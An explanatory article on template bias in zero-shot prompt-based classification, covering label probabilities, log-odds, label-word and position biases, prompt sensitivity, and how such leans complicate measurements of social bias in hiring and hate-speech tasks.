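# Template bias in zero-shot prompting of language models

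## How a language model picks a label from a template

A large language model can sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, without being trained for that task. The user puts each text into a template, fixed wording that ends where the answer should go, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Template bias, a tilt toward one answer that exists before the model receives any text to judge, can distort this comparison.

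### Next-token probabilities

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that can predict the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "So long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a very low one.

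Strictly speaking, the entries in the list are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with the preceding space attached, and changing a letter's case can produce a different token. The German word "Energieinhalt" is split into three tokens. A word's next-token probability is the probability the model gives to that word's token immediately after the text it has received.

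The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary in two stages. Its neural network first computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a four-word vocabulary, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

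A chatbot writes by picking a token from such a list, adding it to the text, computing a new list and repeating. Classification needs only one list. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". The model computes the list for the next token, and the label is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability.

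### Templates, label words and demonstrations

The template is the part of the Jackie Chan sentence that stays the same for every input. It surrounds the input and turns it into a task for the model. In the template "Review: [text] Sentiment:", the brackets mark the slot for the input. The prompt is the text the model receives, which is the template with its slot filled.

A label word is the word whose probability stands for a class, and someone has to choose one for each class. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) gives "good" and "bad" as label words for a sentiment task. *kNN-Prompt* (2022) adds "It was" after the review in its sentiment template and uses "great" and "terrible". (That paper calls the mapping from classes to words a "verbalizer", a term from Schick and Schütze.) Both pairs represent the same two classes, but the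 words are different tokens, and the model gives each token its own probability.

A prompt can also include demonstrations, which are example inputs with their correct labels. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), an early study of prompting GPT-3 with demonstrations, shows a prompt with two of them. "Subpar acting." is labeled Negative and "Beautiful film." is labeled Positive, followed by "Amazing." with its label left blank for the model to supply. The demonstrations add text before the blank but do not change the model's internal settings. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they seem to help mainly by conveying the task and the answer format, since even demonstrations with wrong labels can improve the results.

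Zero-shot prompting gives the model no demonstrations, unlike few-shot prompting. Some writers use "zero-shot" more broadly. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 English datasets, applies it to any classifier that has not been trained on labelled examples from the tasks in question. Zero-shot prompting appeals to people who have no labelled examples, or whose categories change often, because they can make a new classifier by writing one new template. It is also simpler to study, because only the template, the label words and the input can vary.

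### One review, step by step

For example, the template "Review: [text] Sentiment:" might be paired with the label words Positive and Negative, each assumed to be a single token. Inserting a review gives a prompt such as "Review: A slow start, but I left the cinema happy. Sentiment:", and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. It might give Positive 0.24 and Negative 0.06, and spread the other 0.70 over the rest of its vocabulary. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

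Neither 0.24 nor 0.06 looks much like a verdict. The 0.70 could be sitting on "Mixed", on "positive" with a small p, on a star rating or on a line break. If one of those had more than 0.24, a model left to write its single likeliest token would produce neither label. Someone who wants one of two answers therefore ignores everything else and rescales the two label words so that they sum to one:

Positive: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06) = 0.80

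Negative: 0.06 / (0.24 + 0.06) = 0.20

| Next word | Next-token probability | Label probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Negative | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| All other words | 0.70 | dropped |

The results are the label probabilities. Liusie and colleagues use the same rule for any number of classes. They divide each label word's next-token probability by the sum over all the label words, then choose the class with the highest result. Here that class is Positive, with a probability of 0.80.

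Some researchers apply the softmax to the label tokens' logits alone, which gives the same result as taking the labels' probabilities from the full vocabulary and rescaling them to sum to one. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) does this with the tokens U for unsafe and S for safe. The two methods agree because softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels when one label's probability is divided by the other's. Rescaling also preserves this ratio. For example, 0.24 and 0.06 become 0.80 and 0.20, which are still four to one.

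### Log-odds and the 50% threshold

That ratio is the more convenient quantity to work with. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), as lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College define them, so the odds of rolling a six with a fair die are one to five. With two label probabilities that sum to one, the odds of Positive are just its probability divided by Negative's. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio:

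log-odds = log(0.80 / 0.20) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

The raw next-token probabilities would have given the same answer, since 0.24 / 0.06 is also 4. The logits would too, because the log-odds equal the logit of Positive minus the logit of Negative. In the example, that difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

A log-odds of zero means that both labels have a probability of 0.50, so the model has no preference. Positive values favour the label Positive, and negative values favour Negative. Swapping the two probabilities changes only the sign, so 1.39 becomes −1.39. Adding 1.39 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of Positive by four, whatever the starting point. From even odds, the first such step raises the probability of Positive from 0.50 to 0.80, and the second raises it only to about 0.94, or odds of sixteen to one. Equal steps in log-odds therefore change the probability less as it approaches 0 or 1.

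Positive is the likelier label when its probability is greater than Negative's. This happens exactly when the ratio of the two probabilities is above one, and therefore when the logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is above zero. Equivalently, Positive's label probability is above 0.50, a cutoff that Zhao and colleagues call the "default 50% threshold".

That cut-off is only a default, and nothing in the model fixes it there. A cinema that wants to print only clearly favourable reviews on its posters could require a label probability of 0.90, or log-odds of about 2.20. The review in the example would then not qualify, even though the model and its probabilities would be the same.

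With three or more classes, the model picks the most probable label, even if its probability is below 50%. For example, it picks a label with a probability of 0.40 if the other two have 0.30 each. Log-odds can still compare any two labels, and the model picks the label whose log-odds against every other label are above zero.

### When the label is not the next token

Rescaling hides how much probability the label words had to begin with. Next-token probabilities of 0.0024 and 0.0006 also rescale to 0.80 and 0.20, even though the model put 99.7% of its probability on other tokens. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* therefore records the labels' combined probability before rescaling alongside the rescaled figures. In the review example, that combined probability is 0.30.

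The labels may get a small share of the probability only because the model was about to write something else first. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven openly available models on five classification datasets and found that, when their output was unconstrained, models sometimes began with a bullet point, "Answer:" or formatting marks. In those cases, the probabilities at the first position reflect layout more than the choice of label.

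A prompt works better if it ends where a label is likely to come next. Jurafsky and Martin show a template that lists the choices as (P) Positive and (N) Negative and stops right after an opening parenthesis, where hardly anything but P or N can follow. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) goes further by putting the words "The answer is" and an opening bracket into the model's reply and reading the probabilities from there.

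Label words can also run to several tokens. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the label SUPPORTS becomes three tokens for a Llama model ("S", "UPPORT" and "S"), while REFUTES becomes two. The probability of the whole label is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, computed in practice by adding logarithms. Comparing only the first tokens is risky. The same paper reports rare cases in which the most likely first token belonged to one label and the most likely complete label was the other. The shortcut always fails for "very positive" and "very negative", a pair in Cook and Song's data, because both begin with "very".

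Each extra token in a label can only lower the product of the probabilities. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, which gives a score that is no longer strictly a probability. In Cook and Song's tests with plain-text answers, average accuracy was 72.3% with or without the correction. Replacing the labels with single letters avoids the problem, but it lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points.

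A last obstacle is that companies that sell access to a model may return only part of its list of probabilities, or none, whereas anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read the full list. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values in them, used only the twenty most likely tokens. When one label was among those twenty and its opposite was not, *MoVa* gave the label that was present a probability of 1.0. This is reasonable for ranking texts, but it gives the missing label a probability of zero when its actual probability may only have been too small to make the list, and the log-odds become infinite.

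### What people take the 0.80 to mean

This technique is in use today, and not only in research. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models by ending the prompt where the answer starts and rescaling the probabilities of short labels such as A, B, yes and no. It compared them with commercial services built for the purpose, including TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, which take a description of a situation and return a probability for each option without writing any text. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary language model's next-token probabilities already contain such a decision, and builds decision models by restricting the first answer token to the available labels.

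Labels chosen by reading a model's token probabilities can be accurate. The most accurate model Cook and Song tested this way, Gemma 4 31B, got about 80% of its answers right across datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Aarab's results vary much more with the task. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, did well at separating good reviews from bad but poorly at telling emotions apart.

Users of these systems often want the probability as well as the label. Chen and colleagues mention phishing detection and deciding whether to call in a human as typical uses. In both, the operator can set a cut-off and send doubtful cases to a person. Someone running a review site might publish every review with a probability above 0.75, including the cinema review at 0.80, and check the rest by hand.

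That policy treats the 0.80 as the strength of the evidence in the review, which assumes that the template and the label words contribute nothing. Under that assumption, all 1.39 of the log-odds come from "A slow start, but I left the cinema happy", and the same prompt with no evidence in its slot would give log-odds of zero. But the model computed its probabilities from the whole prompt, including "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and the calculation compared two label words that somebody had picked.

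## What template bias is and how it differs from other label biases

Asking a model for a label without supplying a review directly shows how much "Review:" and "Sentiment:" contribute to the label probabilities. Liu and Wang (2023), in *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning*, tested a template of this form with the label words Positive and Negative. They filled the review slot with content-free inputs, such as "N/A" or an empty string, which should carry no evidence for either label. The model still gave Positive a probability above 90%.

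Liu and Wang use the term template bias for a model's tendency to favour specific answers because of the template alone, in a zero-shot prompt with no demonstrations. It is one kind of label bias, which is any preference for a label that does not come from the input. If the input slot were left empty, a model given an unbiased template would assign each of two labels a probability of 50%, or each of fourteen labels about 7%.

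A lean of 90% can reverse the meaning of a result. The cinema review in the earlier example had odds of four to one for Positive. If its template gave 0.90 with nothing in the slot, the odds started at nine to one and the review lowered them. The review would then count as evidence for Negative, even though the model's label is Positive. (This treats the empty slot as a fair starting point, which is open to dispute.)

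Liu and Wang found template bias in all six classification tasks they tried, from two-way sentiment to sorting encyclopedia articles into 14 topics. They found it in three models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). These results are early, since the models date from 2019 to 2021 and had no training in following instructions. The passage with the 90% figure does not name the model behind it. The bias was a side issue for Liu and Wang, who noticed it distorting their scores while they were trying to choose good demonstrations.

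### What remains without demonstrations

Liu and Wang explain in a footnote that they chose the name "template bias" to distinguish it from the bias Zhao and colleagues had described two years earlier. That work was mainly about prompts with demonstrations, such as the one with "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." When Zhao and colleagues replaced its final input with "N/A", GPT-3 should have been undecided, but it gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, or log-odds of 0.48. The prompt has one demonstration of each label, so an unequal number of demonstrations cannot explain the lean toward Positive. The lean might come from their order, since the Positive one is last, or from the template or the label words.

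Zhao and colleagues traced such leans to three habits of the model:

- **Majority label bias** is a preference for the label that most demonstrations carry. A single demonstration can be enough, because the model often just repeats its label. On DBPedia, the set of encyclopedia articles, the average accuracy of a small GPT-3 model fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.
- **Recency bias** is a preference for the label that appeared last. After three Positive demonstrations and one Negative, nearly 90% of the small model's predictions were Negative.
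- **Common token bias** is a preference for words that were frequent in the model's training text. GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, which has equal numbers of articles on each.

Without demonstrations, there are no example labels, so majority label bias disappears and recency bias loses its usual cause. Common token bias can remain; Zhao and colleagues used predictions from zero-shot prompts for their word-frequency analysis.

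Something like recency bias could also come from the template. Liu and Wang's template for sorting questions by type opens with a sentence that lists all six labels, from Number to Abbreviation. Another of their templates puts "True or False?" just before the answer. A model that tends to repeat recent words could repeat one of these labels, but Zhao and colleagues measured recency bias only for the labels of demonstrations.

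The two papers therefore differ less than the footnote suggests. Zhao and colleagues also ran their content-free correction on zero-shot prompts, which required measuring the bias that Liu and Wang later named. Liu and Wang used the same six datasets and took their templates from the earlier paper. Their contribution was to treat the zero-shot bias as a problem in its own right.

### Label words, context and domain

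*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts label biases by the part of the prompt they come from. It writes the probability of a label as P(y | x, C), where y is the label word, x is the input and C is the context around the input. Each of the three can bias the prediction.

Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label word regardless of context. Fei and colleagues give common token bias as an example. Context-label bias comes from the context, including the demonstrations and the template. Domain-label bias comes from the kind of text in the dataset. Fei and colleagues illustrate it with a model that classifies patients as sick or healthy from medical notes. Medical language mostly appears in texts about sick people, so the vocabulary alone may push the model toward "sick", even when the note describes a healthy patient.

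They found a strong case of this in a set of Twitter posts labeled "neutral" or "hate". When they filled the slot with random English words, GPT-J's predictions favored neither label. When they used random words from the posts instead, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. Random words make no statement, and the two classes are nearly equal in size, so 0.95 is far higher than the data would justify. Movie reviews showed no such shift.

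Fei and colleagues score each dataset by adding up the absolute differences in each label's probability between the two kinds of random words, then halving the sum. If random English words give both labels a probability of exactly 0.50, the highest possible score is 0.50, and the Twitter case scores 0.45. Datasets for detecting things such as hate or irony generally had the highest scores.

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) adopts all three types in this typology and adds "reasoning-label bias", a tendency to take shortcuts on complex problems.

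This scheme has no separate category for template bias. In a zero-shot prompt with an empty slot, the context C is only the template and the input x has no content, but the label words remain. The label probabilities measured with this prompt therefore reflect both vanilla-label bias and the template's share of context-label bias. Demonstrations and the dataset's vocabulary don't affect them, although a template can itself contain domain vocabulary, such as "Tweet:" or "Patient notes:", that indicates what kind of text will follow. Under Fei and colleagues' definitions, these words would count as context, though they may work through the same word associations as domain-label bias.

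### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

A single result of 90% cannot show how much of the bias comes from the words Positive and Negative and how much comes from the wording around them. Changing one while keeping the other fixed can help separate the two effects.

| Change | Keep the same | A shift in the lean points to |
|---|---|---|
| Label words | Template and input | Vanilla-label bias |
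| Wording of the template | Label words and input | Context-label bias |
| Vocabulary of the input | Template and label words | Domain-label bias |

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) kept one plain template, a sentence followed by "Answer:", and varied the label words. They tried 20 pairs of label words in five recent models with eight or nine billion parameters. Two of the models generate text from left to right, as GPT-3 does. The other three are diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out positions over several rounds.

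All five models favored "circle" over "square" when given no demonstrations, with average probabilities between 0.70 and 0.83. The inputs were real sentences, which neither shape describes, so this preference can hardly reflect their content. The three diffusion models averaged 0.77, 0.70 and 0.56 for "positive" over "negative".

In their cleanest comparison, Guo and Yuan labelled the same movie-review sentences with ten different pairs of opposites, so that only the label words changed. Each label in a pair was correct for half of the test sentences. With eight demonstrations in alternating order, Llama-3 answered "kind" rather than "cruel" for 99% of the test sentences, but "light" rather than "dark" for only 54%.

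They say earlier work had changed label words only together with the whole template. This is true of Zhao and colleagues, whose 15 prompt formats for movie reviews include some with new label words, but Fei and colleagues had already compared three pairs of label words on the Twitter data.

Label words in such a test should have the same number of tokens, so that length does not affect the result. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats length effects as a separate bias. Guo and Yuan repeated their test with three new label pairs of matched length and found the same pattern, so length cannot fully explain it.

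The evidence on the second change, rewording the template, is less direct. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) studied 12 open models on questions with fixed answers such as Yes and No. They averaged each answer's log probability over a balanced set of questions and subtracted that average from the answer's score. If the bias came only from the answer words, averages from one prompt format should also correct scores in another.

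Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether bias corrections transfer between three prompt formats: the question alone, the question with a one-line instruction, and the question with an instruction and two demonstrations. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Only 65 of 624 transfers (10.42%) succeeded. The threshold is strict and one format adds demonstrations, so the test does not isolate the effect of rewording. Still, the low success rate is hard to reconcile with a bias that comes only from the words Yes and No.

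*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) uses the name "prompt bias" for nearly the same phenomenon in prompts that retrieve facts. One of its templates is "[X] used to communicate in [Mask].", where the model fills in a language for the person named at [X]. When a meaningless token replaced the person's name, BERT-base, an older model that fills in blanks, strongly favoured particular answers, whereas an unbiased model would spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.

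Fei and colleagues made the third change when they compared random English words with random words from the dataset. This comparison isolates the vocabulary of the input well, because the template and label words stay the same and both word lists have the average length of a real text. But the result also depends on the label words. When they replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with X and Y, the source of the random words made little difference to their corrections. The words in the posts had pushed the model toward "hate", and X has no such associations.

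The three biases therefore interact, so they cannot be measured separately and added up. For example, a template ending in "Sentiment:" may favour "Positive" far more than one ending in "Answer:" does, because "Positive" follows more naturally from "Sentiment:". Swapping the label words shows how much the model's preference depends on them under one template, but that dependence may differ under another.

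### Option letters and positions

When a template offers lettered options, a model may favour the letter B or whichever option comes second. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models for both biases in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised the model's accuracy on a large exam benchmark from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

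An option's letter and position normally go together, since B marks the second option. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters so that B could appear beside any option. Only a preference for the letter could then make the model consistently favor B. They also removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, so only a preference for position could remain.

They grouped the questions by correct letter, calculated accuracy for each group, and used the standard deviation of the four results to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this was 5.5 percentage points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Most of its bias was therefore a preference for particular letters. Some other models, including llama-30B, still had a marked position preference.

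If letters such as A and B serve as the label words in a zero-shot prompt, a model's preference for one of them is part of template bias. A model can prefer an option for its position only when the prompt lists options, and "Review: [text] Sentiment:" lists none. A template that asks "Positive or Negative?" lists two, and reversing them would show whether their order affects the model's answer.

Newer models still have some of this bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four answer positions and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly with no demonstrations, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for Qwen3-235B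 and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but did not change it for GPT-5.2.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but this is only roughly true of the direct answers, where DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gap of 1.6 points, much smaller than its larger successor's. Their test also kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their measure of position bias includes any preference for a particular letter.

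### Accuracy that changes with the prompt

Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a model's accuracy between prompts that ask for the same thing. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts with demonstrations could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues raised a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on movie reviews from 54.3% to 93.4% by reordering four demonstrations.

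Template bias is a single prompt's tendency to push the model toward a particular label, such as Positive. It can be measured without a second prompt or correct answers. Prompt sensitivity has no direction, and measuring it takes at least two prompts and a set of correct answers.

Template bias and sensitivity to the choice of template can each occur without the other. If ten templates all added 2.20 to the log-odds of Positive and were otherwise equally good, they would have the same accuracy, so there would be a large bias and no sensitivity. A bias may also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose every favourable review adds 6 to the log-odds and every unfavourable one subtracts 6. A bias of 2.20 would then change the probabilities but not the labels. The errors occur on mixed reviews, whose evidence is weaker than the bias. In practice, bias and sensitivity often occur together, and Liusie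 and colleagues attribute part of the difference in accuracy between equivalent prompts to a bias toward certain classes.

Researchers disagree about how serious prompt sensitivity still is. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but does little to reduce sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of it to how answers are scored. When they scored Gemma-2 by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005.

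This is reassuring for people who read a model's written answers, but less so for people who classify text by comparing label probabilities, because that method produced the wide range.

### Another meaning of the term in image models

The term "template bias" also appears in work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a distortion that arises because some images resemble the blank caption "a photo of a" more than others do. In a set of satellite pictures, CLIP's accuracy rose with the images' similarity to the blank caption, with a correlation of 0.9.

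Their measure describes how well a template fits a particular image, so it cannot be calculated without an image. Liu and Wang's template bias, by contrast, is a tendency to favor a label, and it appears when the input slot is empty.

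## Template bias and social bias

Social bias is a difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people, such as women and men. Template bias favours a label, such as Positive or "yes", whoever the text is about.

The two biases also need different tests. Emptying the input slot reveals template bias. To find social bias, researchers keep the input and change only the group it names. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, did this for 70 yes-or-no decisions, including loans, visas and job offers. One prompt describes an accountant with glowing references but little experience and asks whether to hire her. Using every combination of age, race and gender for each of the 70 decisions produced 9,450 prompts.

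A hiring template biased toward "yes" leads to too many offers, and one biased toward "no" turns away good applicants, regardless of the applicants' group. Social bias denies some people an offer that others with the same record receive. Tamkin and colleagues define discrimination as unjust treatment of this kind, based on characteristics such as race or gender.

### A hiring template with and without each bias

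Suppose a template describes an applicant and ends with "Should we hire this person? Answer:". The label words are Yes and No. The applicant's strengths and weaknesses cancel out, so an unbiased model would give Yes a probability of 0.50. Two versions of the description differ only in whether the applicant belongs to group A or group B.

Template bias, where present, adds 2.20 to the log-odds of Yes for everyone, which multiplies the odds by nine. Social bias, where present, makes the odds of Yes four times as high for A as for B, a gap of 1.39 in log-odds. These invented numbers give the following probabilities of Yes:

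| | No gap between groups | Gap of 1.39 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No lean | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.67, B 0.33 |
| Lean of 2.20 to Yes | A 0.90, B 0.90 | A 0.95, B 0.82 |

Template bias and social bias can each occur without the other. A model with only template bias strongly favours Yes but treats the groups identically. If the model has only social bias, an empty slot would give Yes a probability of 0.50, and a test for template bias would detect no problem.

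In this example, the log-odds are a simple sum:

log-odds of Yes = lean of the template + evidence about the applicant + effect of the group

Swapping the group doesn't change the first two terms, so subtracting one result from the other cancels them. Emptying the slot removes the last two terms and leaves only the lean. In real models, these effects may not simply add, and a template's wording could change the effect of the group as well as the lean.

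When both biases are present, the template's lean toward Yes shrinks the difference in probability between the applicants from about 33 percentage points to 13, although the gap in log-odds is still 1.39. Both applicants now get a Yes, so a firm that looked only at the decisions would see no disparity. If the firm then corrected only the template bias, it would hire A and reject B.

The lean can also widen the difference. For a weaker applicant, whose record subtracts 2.20 from the log-odds, the model without the lean gives Yes a probability of 0.18 for A and 0.05 for B, and rejects both. The lean offsets the weak record and raises the probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, so the difference grows from 13 points to 33 and only A gets the job.

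Tamkin and colleagues measured discrimination in log-odds because, they note, a favoured group has little room to rise if the probability of "yes" is already 95%. Their discrimination score compares each group's log-odds with those of a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1.0 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but would raise 0.95 only to 0.98. A constant shift toward "yes" adds the same amount to both log-odds, so it cancels out of the comparison.

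In one set of tests, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt suggested them through a name instead of stating them.

### When the label words name groups

The two biases are harder to separate when the label words are "he" and "she", because a preference for one label is then also a preference for one gender. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem two years before Zhao and colleagues used content-free inputs to correct GPT-3. It studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, using sentences such as "___ is a programmer". If BERT favors "he" in such sentences whatever the occupation, a high probability for "he" in this one is weak evidence that BERT associates programmers with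 men.

To measure that general preference, Kurita and colleagues also blanked out the job, giving "___ is a ___". They then divided the probability of each pronoun in the first sentence by its probability in the second:

association with "he" = log [ P(he, job given) / P(he, job blank) ]

The bias score is this value for "he" minus the same value for "she". Equivalently, it is the log-odds of "he" over "she" with the job given, minus the log-odds with the job blank. For example, if "he" is six times as probable as "she" when the job is given and three times as probable when it is blank, the score is log 6 − log 3 = log 2, or about 0.69.

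The score was tested on BERT using five associations from earlier research, such as men with careers and women with family. All five were statistically significant, with effect sizes from 0.85 to 1.13. None was significant under an older method, which compares the model's internal representations of words.

Kurita and colleagues took 1,000 highly paid positions from a Maryland county's salary records and found that BERT associated 88.5% of the job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she". The same was true of 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. They concluded that BERT is strongly biased toward male pronouns and warned against using it to filter CVs.

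The trait results are hard to read as a stereotype about men's character, since praise and criticism favoured "he" about equally often. The correction may have left some of the template's bias towards "he" in place. Filling the second blank with an adjective may raise the probability of "he" regardless of the adjective's meaning.

The correction can also remove social bias from the score. A model's tendency to treat an unknown person as male is a social bias, and dividing by the probability from the blank sentence removes it. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) still uses the method, applying it to gender and character traits, and calls the preference in the blank sentence "implicit prior bias". Reporting that preference alongside the corrected score would keep the information that the correction removes.

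### Rewording the test

If these scores measured only the model's bias about a group, rewording the templates without changing their meaning should barely affect the scores. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by rewording established bias tests for four tasks and running them on versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

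In research on social bias, a "template" usually means a test sentence with a slot for a person or group. For three of the four tasks, Seshadri and colleagues trained RoBERTa as a classifier that needs no prompt, so their rewordings changed the input. Those results show that social-bias scores can change when the test sentences are reworded, but they do not measure template bias.

One of these tasks was sentiment classification, where the original templates included "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]". One rewording was "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". For each version, Seshadri and colleagues checked whether the classifier rated sentences about men or women as significantly more positive. The result changed for 13 of 40 rewordings. Nine removed a significant difference in favor of men, three introduced one, and one reversed the difference to favor women.

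The fourth task is closer to template bias. It used Kurita and colleagues' corrected score, and the model filled in a word for the person. The percentages below are the shares of traits more strongly associated with men:

| Wording | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| [Person] is [trait] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [Person] was [trait] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [Person] can be described as [trait] | 6.09% | 2.74% |

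Changing "is" to "was" triples the figures, while whether the traits are good or bad makes little difference. This suggests that, even after the correction, much of the score reflects a preference for male or female words that comes from the sentence's wording. Someone who tried only one sentence could report that RoBERTa associates most traits with men, or almost none, depending on the sentence.

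Another 2022 study, *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, reached consistent findings with a wider set of models and more varied rewordings.

Tamkin and colleagues found more stable results when they rewrote their decision prompts in several styles, including a formal bulleted list, an emotional appeal and a sloppy version with typos. The direction of discrimination stayed largely the same, although emotional wording increased it and the bulleted list reduced it. The results may be more stable because the scores are averaged across 70 decisions and the prompts use paragraph-long descriptions, so a quirk in one short sentence has less influence.

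### Changing the form of the task

Akyürek, Paik and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning*, made a larger change by giving T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, the same content in two forms. One form asked a question about a short text. The other gave the text and a statement, and asked whether the text implied the statement. T0's training included the first form but not the second.

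The test material covered 16 stereotypes. For example, one text says that men outnumber women in many surgical specialties, and the stereotyped statement is that most patients will prefer male surgeons because of their expertise. The text neither supports nor contradicts the statement. A second version swaps the groups. The score is 100 if the model accepts the stereotyped version and rejects the swapped one, −100 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it gives the same answer to both.

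The average score was 19.41 for questions and 6.79 for implications. Rewording the questions barely changed the average, which became 19.99, but scores for individual stereotypes changed considerably. For example, the score for the stereotype of men as breadwinners rose from 9.03 to 19.79. On average, the choice between questions and implications therefore affected scores more than the wording of the questions did.

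Template bias could produce part of this difference. A model biased strongly enough toward "yes" would accept both versions and score 0, even if its log-odds differed between the groups. The lower score for implications could therefore mean that T0 relied less on stereotypes, or that template bias kept its answers from changing. Akyürek and colleagues checked that T0 was not guessing at random. On control items with clear answers, it did slightly better with implications than with questions. This check does not rule out a bias toward one answer on the items without a clear answer, where it would matter most.

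They also converted BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes. Many BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is an option such as "Unknown". On these, T0's bias score for gender fell from 43.59 with questions to 4.49 with implications, but its score for race hardly changed, going from 12.59 to 12.77.

In *DeCAP*, a study of prompts intended to reduce bias, Bae, Choi and Lee (2025) compared three templates on BBQ. The first gave just the question, the second added an instruction to answer it as multiple choice, and the third also asked for a single letter. Average accuracy across eight models was 48.94%, 48.54% and 46.93%, respectively. Some models changed more. Llama3-instruct, for example, fell from 70.11% with the first template to 58.17% with the third. Bae and colleagues reported only accuracy for this comparison, so it cannot show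 whether the template changed how the models treated different groups.

Bae and colleagues' main results, all from the third template, show that a model can favor some answers over others with little social bias. On questions whose correct answer was "Unknown", Llama2-7B chose it only 7.67% of the time, far less often than random guessing would. But its bias score was just 3.93 out of 100, because it named the stereotyped person about as often as the other one. FLAN-T5 3B chose "Unknown" 46.26% of the time and had a bias score of 27.52. Bae and colleagues did not test the template with an empty input slot, so Llama2-7B's low rate of "Unknown" answers may not be template bias in the strict sense.

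### A lean to "hate" and who bears the errors

Hate-speech detection is a harder case, because a lean that is the same for every text can still harm some groups more than others. Fei and colleagues measured 0.95 for "hate" using random words, which describe no particular group. Suppose a classifier adds 2.20 to the log-odds of "hate" for every post. With a probability cut-off of 0.50, this changes the label of posts whose log-odds were originally between −2.20 and 0. The classifier now catches the hateful posts in that range but also flags the harmless ones.

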